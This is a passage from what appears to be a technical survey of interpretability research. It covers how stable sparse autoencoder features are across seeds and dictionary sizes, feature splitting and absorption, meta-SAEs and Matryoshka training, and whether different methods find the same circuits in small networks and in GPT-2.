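The activation function has a large effect. Before Paulo and Belrose, researchers had mostly found SAEs to be stable across seeds, and Paulo and Belrose cite figures above 90% for GPT-2. They attribute the difference to those SAEs being smaller and using the older design with a sparsity penalty (often called ReLU SAEs, after the function that sets negative values to zero). Size is a doubtful explanation for one of the cited studies. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun,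 Taylor and colleagues (2024) found similar features across seeds in a dictionary that started with 46,080 directions, of which about 26,000 stayed in use.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the designs directly, on the same layer of GPT-2 and with the same dictionary size:

| SAE design | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
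| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Batch Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |

ReLU SAEs agree far more often but reconstruct the activations less well. Using ReLU doesn't guarantee agreement either, because Li's SAEs on DINOv2 were also ReLU SAEs.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite ranking on Pythia 160M: Top-k SAEs were among the most consistent designs, and ReLU SAEs were less consistent. They averaged the similarity over all matched pairs (about 0.80 for Top-k) instead of counting pairs above a threshold, and their ReLU SAEs contained many latents that almost never fire, which lowered the average. They also tuned each design for the highest consistency. So the ranking may well depend on the measure and the tuning.

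Two studies of the same layer of the same model got very different results. Jedryszek and Crook trained Top-k SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia 70M, and fewer than 10% of the latents had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, and 64% of the latents had such a match in both of two other runs. Training length is one possible reason for the difference, since Lim and colleagues saw far fewer stable latents early in training. Their runs also shared one data order, which they expect makes the dictionaries easier to match. Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues fixed the data order too, so fully independent runs might agree less than the runs in these three papers did.

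Jedryszek and Crook raised agreement between runs by adding a penalty on large weights. The strictly shared fraction rose from under 2% to about 35% of the latents still in use, but the penalty also killed about 90% of the latents, and they suspect that much of the benefit came from the smaller dictionary. Other gains in agreement may not be real. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that archetypal SAEs, which tie each direction to examples from the data, had seemed stable because every run started from the same weights. Runs that reuse a seed agree perfectly, so their agreement isn't evidence about the network.

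### Does a matching direction mean a matching feature?

All these counts treat two latents as the same feature if they point in similar directions. To test whether such latents also have similar meanings, Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Lim and colleagues checked whether matched latents activate on the same tokens. The activations of a stable latent and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of the latent and its second-best match were practically unrelated.

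Li set a harder test. He removed one latent's contribution from the activations, ran the rest of the network and recorded the change in the output, $\delta$. He then did the same with the latent's match from another seed, which gave a change $\delta'$, and computed

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert \delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

over a set of images. A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the original effect. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the dictionary size. Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7. But at the DINOv2 layer with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs that cleared both thresholds still failed.

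So the usual threshold works better for ruling out matches than for establishing them. Li tested only vision networks, so we can only guess whether the same holds in language models. If it does, some latents that count as shared would behave differently when researchers use them to edit the network.

### What the unstable features contribute

Stable features contribute much more than unstable ones to reconstruction and next-token prediction in the SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues studied. They deleted random groups of latents and measured how much worse the reconstruction became, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when given that reconstruction. Unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones), so they compared deleting a group of stable latents with deleting four times as many unstable ones. Deleting the unstable latents still did much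 less damage, even though together they fired more often.

Stable and unstable latents also have different explanations. Unstable latents tend to respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tor" or "Div", while stable ones more often respond to a phrase or a grammatical role, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the explanations and some labelled examples, GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable latents with 88% accuracy.

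This makes the disagreement between seeds less alarming, because the dictionaries differ mostly in latents that have little effect on the average prediction. But the average is taken over ordinary text, and a latent that fires on one token in 500 can barely affect it. Someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour might care about such a latent. Song and colleagues likewise found that the rarest features were the least consistent, with a mean similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent.

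Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary mostly out of stable features. They pooled the directions from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on standard benchmarks. A dictionary built from the directions that reappeared least often did much worse.

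An SAE can therefore have stable features without being less accurate, at least when several SAEs are trained first. The experiment doesn't show that a single training run could achieve the same. During the brief training, some of the chosen features drifted towards directions that reappear less often. This suggests that the less stable directions help with reconstruction and are not just noise.

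### Different divisions of the same region

An unstable feature might be missing from the other run, or the other run might cover the same part of activation space with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the second case is common. They looked at the subspace spanned by a run's unstable latents, which is the set of all linear combinations of their directions. Many different sets of directions can span the same subspace. For example, any two non-parallel directions in a plane span that plane.

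The unstable directions occupied roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's residual stream, while an equal number of stable directions occupied about 620. The main dimensions of the unstable set in one run also captured the unstable directions of other runs well. A simple classifier trained to identify the unstable directions of one SAE worked almost as well on another.

This is good evidence that the runs share a region, but at 450 dimensions the region is large. Even a random subspace of that size would capture nearly 60% of the squared length of an average direction, so some overlap between runs is guaranteed. The classifier result is more convincing because it shows that the unstable directions differ from the others in a way that carries over from run to run.

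Gerasimov and colleagues then built an artificial example to show that the mechanism can work. It had 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs trained on mixtures of these features recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the other 20 had a match in only about a quarter of the other runs, although the SAEs did find the plane.

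The experimenters put the 20 features in the plane themselves, so this example has one right answer, and the runs disagree because training fails to find it. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the features from what the SAEs had failed to reconstruct, though they relied on knowing how many there were. Disagreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that a network has no true features.

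Runs can disagree even when each has recovered the true features well. In another artificial test, Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents to represent 80 known features. Each run recovered the known features with a mean similarity of 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77 because they used their spare latents differently.

Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded regions were more stable across training runs. They had expected the reverse, since a crowded region seemed to leave more room for different choices. They measured crowding as the average cosine similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, crowding alone identified the stable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency. Combining six such statistics from a single run raised this to 87%.

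Matched latents fired on the same tokens, most reliably in the most crowded regions. This suggests that crowded latents don't match just because they have more chances to come within 45 degrees of something in the other dictionary. Lim and colleagues conclude that these matches recover the feature itself and not just a nearby direction in a shared subspace.

That makes the artificial example of Gerasimov and colleagues look less like a real dictionary, though it does not refute their claim, which is about the features that fail to match. The unstable features in their example were twenty in one plane, which were bound to have close neighbours, whereas the unstable latents in the dictionaries of Lim and colleagues tended to be isolated.

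Li's experiments suggest that sharing a region is not enough to make one dictionary translatable into another. If two SAEs merely divide the same region differently, combining latents from one should rebuild a latent from the other. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE to reproduce the contribution of a latent in the first. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 pairs without a strong match, and the rebuilt version passed the output test for at most 11 of them. Two dictionaries can span the same subspace but activate their latents on different inputs, in which case no fixed combination of latents from one will reproduce the other. The experiments used vision networks and covered all weakly matched latents, not just the unstable ones.

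So part of the disagreement between seeds is about how to divide a region that every run finds. How much that matters depends on what a researcher claims. Suppose two runs both find a region of GPT-2's activation space devoted to how words begin, and one run's dictionary contains a latent for words that start with "Tor". Both dictionaries support the claim that the region exists, and further runs can test it. But the other run's dictionary conflicts with the claim that "Tor" is one of the basic parts from which the network builds the region, and similar reconstruction scores would not show which dictionary is right.

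## Does a larger dictionary find the same features in finer detail?

A larger dictionary splits some features of a smaller one into finer ones. It also adds features that the smaller one lacks, merges some that the smaller one keeps separate, and leaves gaps in others.

Researchers call the first of these changes feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an example from Bricken and colleagues, whose SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three: one for the letters, one for the digits, and one for base64 text that encodes ordinary characters. If splitting were the only change, a larger dictionary would add detail without contradicting the smaller one.

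### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents. They also compared two published SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Their first method, stitching, builds a reconstruction from some latents of one SAE and some of another, without retraining either:

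$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i \in L_0} f_{0,i}(x)\, d_{0,i} + \sum_{j \in L_1} f_{1,j}(x)\, d_{1,j}$$

Here $L_0$ and $L_1$ are the latents taken from each SAE, and $b$ is a weighted average of their two offsets.

Leask and colleagues add one latent from a larger dictionary to a small dictionary and measure how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent supplies something the small dictionary lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the latent duplicates what is already there, and they call it a reconstruction latent.

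The coloured shapes example shows why duplication raises the error. The dictionary with three colours and three shapes reconstructs a blue square exactly, from "blue" and "square". If we add the "blue square" latent from the nine-latent dictionary, the reconstruction contains two units of blue and two of square. If the blue and square directions are perpendicular and have length one, the squared error rises from 0 to 2.

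Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classified the latents by direction. For GPT-2, they counted a latent in the larger dictionary as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7. For Gemma, they used a threshold of 0.4 after looking at how similarity related to the change in error.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary are novel compared with the smallest, and adding them all to the smallest cut its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smallest dictionary has a similarity of only about 0.3. Where this latent is active, the smallest dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, and the larger one's is 0.29 higher.

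Different seeds alone would produce some novel latents. But when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the threshold, so variation between runs can't explain why 43% lacked one here. (Their rule ignores the encoder and lets several latents share a counterpart, which helps explain why 94% is so much higher than the overlap that Paulo and Belrose found.)

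Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts instead of being added alongside them. To choose the replacements, Leask and colleagues link every pair of latents whose similarity is above the threshold and swap each connected group as a whole. In the coloured-shape example, "blue square" has a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.707, to both "blue" and "square", so it links them. "Red square" likewise links "square" to "red", and similar links join all fifteen latents into one group. Swapping the six colour and shape latents for the nine combinations leaves the error at zero and reduces the number of active latents from two to one.

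The GPT-2 dictionaries behaved similarly. Leask and colleagues went from 768 latents to 12,288 in stages, each time adding the novel latents first and then swapping the others. The additions increased the number of active latents, and the swaps reduced it. The error fell on average in both phases, although they report in an appendix that swaps generally raised it.

In some of the connected groups, one latent in the small dictionary split into several in the large one. In others, one latent in the large dictionary was close to several in the small one. Leask and colleagues interpret these as compositions, such as "blue square" from "blue" and "square". Finer detail alone wouldn't produce them, because it would split features without combining them.

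The novel latents are good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, and completeness is one of the three properties that canonical units would need. But stitching can't show that any dictionary is complete, because it only compares one dictionary with another, and a larger one might always add something.

### Taking latents apart

If large dictionaries contain compounds, it should be possible to split them into simpler parts. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE instead of on a network's activations. They trained theirs on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary, and it learned 2,304 directions of its own, called meta-latents. It rebuilt each original direction from about four meta-latents on average.

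In the best-known example, the latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, activities, Ireland and words starting with R. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

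To test whether such lists are informative, Leask and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini the explanations of one latent's active meta-latents and asked which of five latents they described. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. However, the four wrong options were random latents, so recognising the general topic was often enough. For example, knowing only that the answer involved science would probably be enough to pick out Einstein.

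The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retraining the encoder made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large dictionaries are often combinations of the latents found by smaller ones, and so are not atomic.

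### How much of a latent do its pieces explain?

The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions. A rough calculation suggests that a meta-SAE of this size would explain perhaps a tenth if the 49,152 directions were random. The dictionary clearly has a lot of shared structure, but almost half of the variance remains unexplained.

The part of a latent that a meta-dictionary leaves out might be what matters most about it. A model that completes sentences about Einstein has to tell him apart from other famous German scientists, such as Max Planck. If part of the Einstein direction is specific to him, a small meta-dictionary is too small to include it, and it ends up in the error. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, accepts that latents like this one are blends but adds that Einstein may still deserve a place in the dictionary.

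The explained part is also ambiguous. Suppose a general feature has split into many specific latents, each with a similarity of about 0.74 to a shared direction. A single meta-latent for that direction would explain 0.74², or about 55%, of each latent. So the figure alone doesn't show whether the latents are combinations of several parts or variations on one. The Einstein example looks more like a combination, but a few examples can't show how common combinations are.

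The result also depends on the size of the meta-SAE. With 49,152 meta-latents, it could store a copy of every latent and reconstruct each one perfectly from its copy, so every latent would look atomic. With 20 meta-latents, the Einstein latent might split into something like "people" and "Europe". Leask and colleagues chose a meta-dictionary about a twentieth the size of the original, and Levinson chose one about a tenth, without testing how the choice affects the result.

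A meta-SAE also has its own seed, so a second one might divide Einstein differently.

### Which dictionary would a test based on error choose?

Dictionaries of different sizes don't tie, unlike Li's five DINOv2 SAEs, which had almost the same error and sparsity. In the GPT-2 series from Leask and colleagues, the error falls with every doubling:

| Latents in the dictionary | Average number active | Mean squared error |
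|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

In dictionaries with 3,072 or more latents, the number of latents active at a time hardly changes with size, so the lower error doesn't come from using more of them at once. A verifier that compared dictionaries by error at a given sparsity would always select the largest, so its answer would be definite but would depend on how large a dictionary anyone could train.

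In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one direction for every activation vector in its training data. It would reconstruct each of those vectors perfectly with one active latent, but it would only be a list of examples. Testing it on new text would reveal this, but might not reveal a milder form of the problem, in which latents stand for frequent combinations of features. For example, the nine-latent dictionary of coloured shapes works perfectly on any new picture that shows one of the nine combinations.

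Training with different seeds can produce several decompositions that are indistinguishable by the usual scores. Decompositions from dictionaries of different sizes do get different scores, but there is little reason to think the best one scores highest.

### When a general feature develops gaps

A general latent can remain in a larger dictionary but become less reliable. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies this in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. One latent seems to detect words that start with S. It fires on most of them but not on "short", which has its own latent.

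On the word "short", the "short" latent represents the first letter in place of the main latent. Chanin and colleagues found the direction for "starts with S" by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations. The "short" latent's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as the main latent's is. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activations. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's tendency to name the right letter. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

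They call this feature absorption and trace it to the sparsity penalty. Whenever "short" is present, so is "starts with S". A dictionary can represent both with two active latents, or it can include the general feature in the specific latent and use only one. Both options reconstruct the input equally well, but the second has a lower penalty, for the same reason as with the blue square.

In an artificial test, an SAE had four latents to learn four known features. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing when the specific one was present. The SAE had enough latents to represent the correct solution, but training led to a different one.

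*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the finer categories is "none of the others". On this view, the main latent means "starts with S but isn't one of the words with its own latent". That description is accurate but hard to guess from the latent's strongest examples.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Larger and sparser dictionaries had more of it, and no choice of size or sparsity removed it. They are less worried about ordinary splitting, such as when one SAE had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a small l. Whether two latents or a single combined one is more useful depends on the question.

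The absorption rate is the share of words for which the probe identifies the first letter, but that letter's own latents don't fire and another latent carries the information. It can be measured because anyone can list the words that start with S. For a property like deception, nobody has a complete list of the cases in which the latent should fire, so a gap would be much harder to notice.

The strength of the penalty can also decide whether the general feature or the specific ones survive. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a family such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as its members, and asks when a dictionary will represent the active members by their shared direction alone. (The paper calls this absorption too, although here the general feature replaces the specific ones.) With $k$ active members, each differing from the shared direction by an amount $\alpha$, the two options cost the same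 when

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

We get this formula by adding a penalty of $\lambda$ to the loss for each active latent. One shared latent gives a loss of $\lambda$ plus a squared error of $\alpha^2$ for each member whose details are lost, while separate latents give a loss of $k\lambda$ with no error. Above $\lambda_c$, the shared latent has the lower loss. With two active members and $\alpha = 0.5$, for instance, the threshold is 0.5. For the same network, setting $\lambda$ to 0.4 should then produce separate latents, and setting it to 0.6 should produce a single latent.

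### Changing the training instead of the size

If these distortions come from the training objective, a different objective might remove them. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, propose training several nested dictionaries at once, like Russian dolls. The smallest consists of the first few latents, the next contains those and some more, and so on. Apart from a small auxiliary term, the loss adds up the error of every nested dictionary:

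$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, and $M$ is the list of nested sizes. Because the first latents have to rebuild the activations without help from the rest, they tend to learn general features. If an early latent for "starts with S" stopped firing on "short", the smallest dictionary would reconstruct that word badly, even if a later latent covered it.

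On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used five nested dictionaries, from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, and compared the result with a Batch Top-k SAE of the same size, both with an average of 40 active latents:

| Measure | Batch Top-k | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

A verifier that compared only error and sparsity would score the Batch Top-k SAE slightly higher, even though it has about ten times as much absorption as the other dictionary. The other dictionary keeps "starts with S", the feature a researcher would be looking for, far more intact.

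Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the problems of large SAEs come from the training objective and are not fundamental limits. Their results support this for absorption, but less so for atomicity. They trained meta-SAEs on Batch Top-k and Matryoshka SAEs with dictionaries of up to 36,864 latents. At the largest size, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the Batch Top-k directions and 42% in the Matryoshka directions. This suggests that Matryoshka latents share less structure, but four meta-latents still account for a good part of each.

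Nested training also depends on the experimenter's choices, because the list of dictionary sizes influences which features count as general. In the coloured-shape example, if the smallest nested dictionary has six latents, the colours and shapes fit perfectly, while any six compounds would miss three of the combinations. But if the smallest has nine, the compounds also fit perfectly and use fewer active latents. With Gemma, Bussmann and colleagues found that the exact number of nested dictionaries was not critical, although changing it traded absorption against other scores.

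The approach recovered a known hierarchy of features in an artificial test. It did no better than other designs on models trained only to play chess or Othello, where researchers can check the latents against the state of the board. These models are much smaller than Gemma, so this isn't strong evidence against the method, but it means the evidence for the method's main advantage comes from language tasks, where most of the features are unknown.

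Later work has tried to improve on these results. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that nested training doesn't fully solve the problems. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to training objectives that measure sparsity separately for each input. It adds a penalty for inconsistency across inputs and reports less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction. *Tree SAE* (2026) tries to learn the hierarchy of features directly.

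Levinson trained an SAE together with a meta-SAE, penalising the SAE whenever the meta-SAE could easily rebuild its directions. On GPT-2 large, the average association between latents firing together fell by 7.5%. Scores for automatically written explanations rose by 7.6%, though only 51.6% of matched latents scored higher than before. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

Levinson's examples also show that "atomic" can mean two things. An ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", and the new one had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". These separate latents are atomic in the sense that each has a single meaning. Leask and colleagues use "atomic" for a latent that can't be built from simpler ones. By that standard, the "me too" latent might not be atomic, because it could be a compound of the word "too" and its position at the end of a sentence.

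### Do lost features come back?

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proposes that networks have atomic features and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common, rather than simply becoming more fragmented. Small dictionaries would then share many features with all larger ones. General features that disappear at medium sizes should also return once the dictionary has room for them alongside their specific versions.

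The paper explains the idea with an invented word. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might call the pair a "sidewalktree", which saves a word each time. But describing a tree on its own would then take a second word to cancel the sidewalk. If trees and sidewalks often appear separately, the ordinary words give shorter descriptions.

The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary.

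However, a general latent could vanish from the larger dictionary and still appear to have a match by direction. The threshold was again 0.7, and an equal mixture of a general feature and a specific one has a similarity of 0.707 to the general feature. Such false matches can't account for most of the result, because the researchers also matched latents by when they fire, and about 60% persisted in one model and 66% in the other.

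They tested whether lost features return, using known hierarchies such as words grouped by their first letters. The 512-latent dictionary had a latent for text beginning with "a", which fired on 96% of text beginning with "ab". In the 2,048-latent dictionary, the corresponding latent fired on only 24% of this text, and a separate "ab" latent fired on 87%. At the largest sizes, a latent for "a" in general was easy to find again. Across all the hierarchies, average recovery of both general and specific features was best at 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

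The largest dictionaries also had 128 active latents per text, compared with 32 for the smallest. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries more active latents, the dip at medium sizes disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active latents rather than from dictionary size. In the GPT-2 series, the dictionary grew 128-fold while the number of active latents stayed near 40, so some of the composition that Leask and colleagues found may have the same cause. But results from embedding models may not apply to language models, where Chanin and colleagues found that adjusting sparsity wasn't enough to remove absorption.

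### Which dictionary contains the parts?

The two accounts differ on which latents are compounds. Leask and colleagues describe latents in a large dictionary as combinations of latents from a small one. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* treats the latents of its largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms and describes the latents of smaller dictionaries as "molecules" built from them. For example, one latent in a 4,096-latent dictionary fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary has separate latents for the electrical device and the films.

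In the coloured-shape example, "blue square" is the sum of "blue" and "square", but no weighted sum of the nine compounds gives "blue" alone, because every compound contains as much shape as colour. An exact decomposition can therefore show which dictionary is more basic. But when decompositions are approximate, researchers can break down the features of either dictionary into sensible pieces from the other.

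If no level of description is privileged, showing that a latent isn't atomic only shows that it can also be described in other terms. This is evidence against the claim that a dictionary lists the network's basic parts, but the dictionary can still be useful. For example, an "Einstein" latent may be a good unit for studying how a model recalls his biography, while a "scientist" latent may be better for studying how it handles professions.

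Both accounts compare dictionaries with each other without testing what the network does with the pieces. Chanin and colleagues did test this, using the word "short". When the model had to name the first letter, the "starts with S" part of the latent affected its answer, and the rest made no significant difference. This is evidence that the model uses that part separately for spelling, but it may well use the whole latent for something else, such as finding the opposite of "short".

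Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. In their benchmarks, the best size varied by dataset. They remain unsure whether canonical units exist and suggest looking for them by other methods. Choosing by task makes the choice of dictionary easier to check, because each dictionary can be tested on the task. But it means giving up on finding one list of parts that would serve for every question about the network, including questions nobody has thought to ask.

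## Do different methods find the same circuits and algorithms?

Different methods often find different circuits for the same behaviour, and one method can find several that all pass its own test. Some of these circuits share many of their main connections and look like versions of one mechanism. In other cases, researchers can't yet tell whether two circuits are competing explanations or different descriptions of the same mechanism.

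### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough for a computer to list every possible circuit. The main example is a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons each and one output, trained to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A full explanation of this network consists of an algorithm built from logic gates, such as "A or B, but not both", and a list of the neurons that carry out each gate.

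Many researchers first find a circuit and then interpret it. To test this approach, Méloux and colleagues tried every circuit in the network and kept those that still computed XOR without error when everything else was removed. They then assigned a logic gate to each neuron. A neuron could count as "A or B", for example, if some threshold on its activation separated the inputs that make "A or B" true from the one that makes it false.

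Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Suppose the algorithm is "(A or B) and not (A and B)", and a researcher thinks that a neuron stands for "A and B". On the input (1, 1), the "A and B" gate is 1 and the algorithm outputs 0. If we change the gate to 0, its value on (1, 0), the output changes to 1. To test the hypothesis, the researcher runs the network on (1, 1), replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on (1, 0), and checks whether the network's output also changes to 1.

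The score for this test, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{b,\,s}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{algorithm's output} = \text{network's output}\right]$$

Here $b$ is the input being run and $s$ is the input that supplies the copied value. Each can be any of four inputs, which gives 16 pairs.

Both approaches produced many explanations. Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all. When they started with algorithms instead, they tried only two, but both fitted, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network with a perfect score.

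### Are these explanations really incompatible?

Two explanations can differ without conflicting if they answer different questions or use different levels of detail. To exclude such cases, Méloux and colleagues compared only explanations of the same kind for the same behaviour. They call two of these explanations incompatible if they contain different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Incompatible explanations disagree about what the network represents and how information gets from the inputs to the output.

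Their worked examples suggest that some of the differences are only in the wording. Four algorithms fit one XOR network perfectly. One computes "A or B" and "not both" and requires both results to be true. Another computes "both" and "neither" and requires both results to be false. These two algorithms use the same pair of neurons, and swapping the labels 0 and 1 on each neuron turns one into the other. But the same algorithm also fits with its "A or B" gate on either of two neurons, and no relabelling removes that disagreement.

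A single circuit can also have several interpretations, and one circuit in this network has 24. In half of them, one first-layer neuron computes "not both" and a second computes "neither", and in the other half they swap roles. The first neuron counts as "not both" when the threshold is −0.003 and as "neither" when it is 0.321.

This makes sense if the neuron has three levels of activation, which fall as more of the inputs are 1. A threshold between the lower two levels gives "not both", and one between the upper two gives "neither". A logic gate has only two values, so the researcher has to choose a threshold, and nothing in the neuron gives a reason to prefer either one. "This neuron counts how many inputs are 1" may well be a better description than either gate, but the vocabulary of logic gates doesn't include it. Some of the 45,500 explanations of the main example may therefore reflect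 a poor choice of vocabulary rather than real uncertainty about the network.

The number of explanations rises steeply with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the approach that starts with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit figures are underestimates because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

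Preferring simpler explanations still left more than one. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations, so training is not the only cause.

Language models are far larger than these networks, which suggests they would have more explanations, but they also use their neurons to compute far more. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per layer to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, with no statistically significant change beyond that. A network that learns only XOR has a lot of spare capacity, so results from it may exaggerate the problem.

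They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers were only three neurons wide, so this is weak evidence about larger networks.

### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for a second one that differs from the first. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this in GPT-2, mainly on indirect object identification. In this task, the prompt is something like "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and the model should give "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

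Their circuits are sets of edges between attention heads, MLP layers, the input and the output. A method called DiscoGP learns an on/off switch for each edge. It favours circuits that do the task alone, use few edges and leave the rest of the model unable to do the task. After finding one circuit, Chen and colleagues ran the search again with an extra penalty for reusing its edges:

$$\text{new loss} = \text{DiscoGP's loss} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{e \in R} p_e$$

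Here $R$ is the set of edges in the first circuit, and $p_e$ measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the search currently favours keeping edge $e$. The whole model has $N$ edges, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each less than 4% of the total, and both produced the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. Chen and colleagues found similar pairs for eight other tasks on grammar and Python code, with overlaps between 5% and 11%.

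This is strong evidence that a perfect score does not identify one set of edges, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 has two separate mechanisms for the task. The two circuits share many heads and MLP layers (64% overlap) and differ mainly in how those parts connect. The penalty also strongly affects the overlap in edges, which was 18.5% when Chen and colleagues changed only the seed.

The two circuits share just 96 edges, but those edges may be disproportionately important. With the first circuit removed, GPT-2 chose the right name only 46% of the time, no better than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. If the second circuit were a fully independent route to the answer, we would expect the model to keep choosing the right name. Either some of the shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the rest of the network interferes with the second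 circuit once the first is gone.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the search to get 20 circuits. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20, which they take as evidence against a common core. But each circuit used only about 3% of the model's edges. If the searches had chosen edges at random, the chance of even one appearing in all 20 circuits would be practically zero. Those 11 edges also did the task with over 90% accuracy by themselves, so they look very much like a common core.

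### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues cut the 11 edges down to three, which form a path from the input through the first MLP layer and a late attention head to the output. This path alone gave the right name 86.7% of the time. When they excluded all three edges from the search, DiscoGP could no longer find a circuit with over 80% accuracy.

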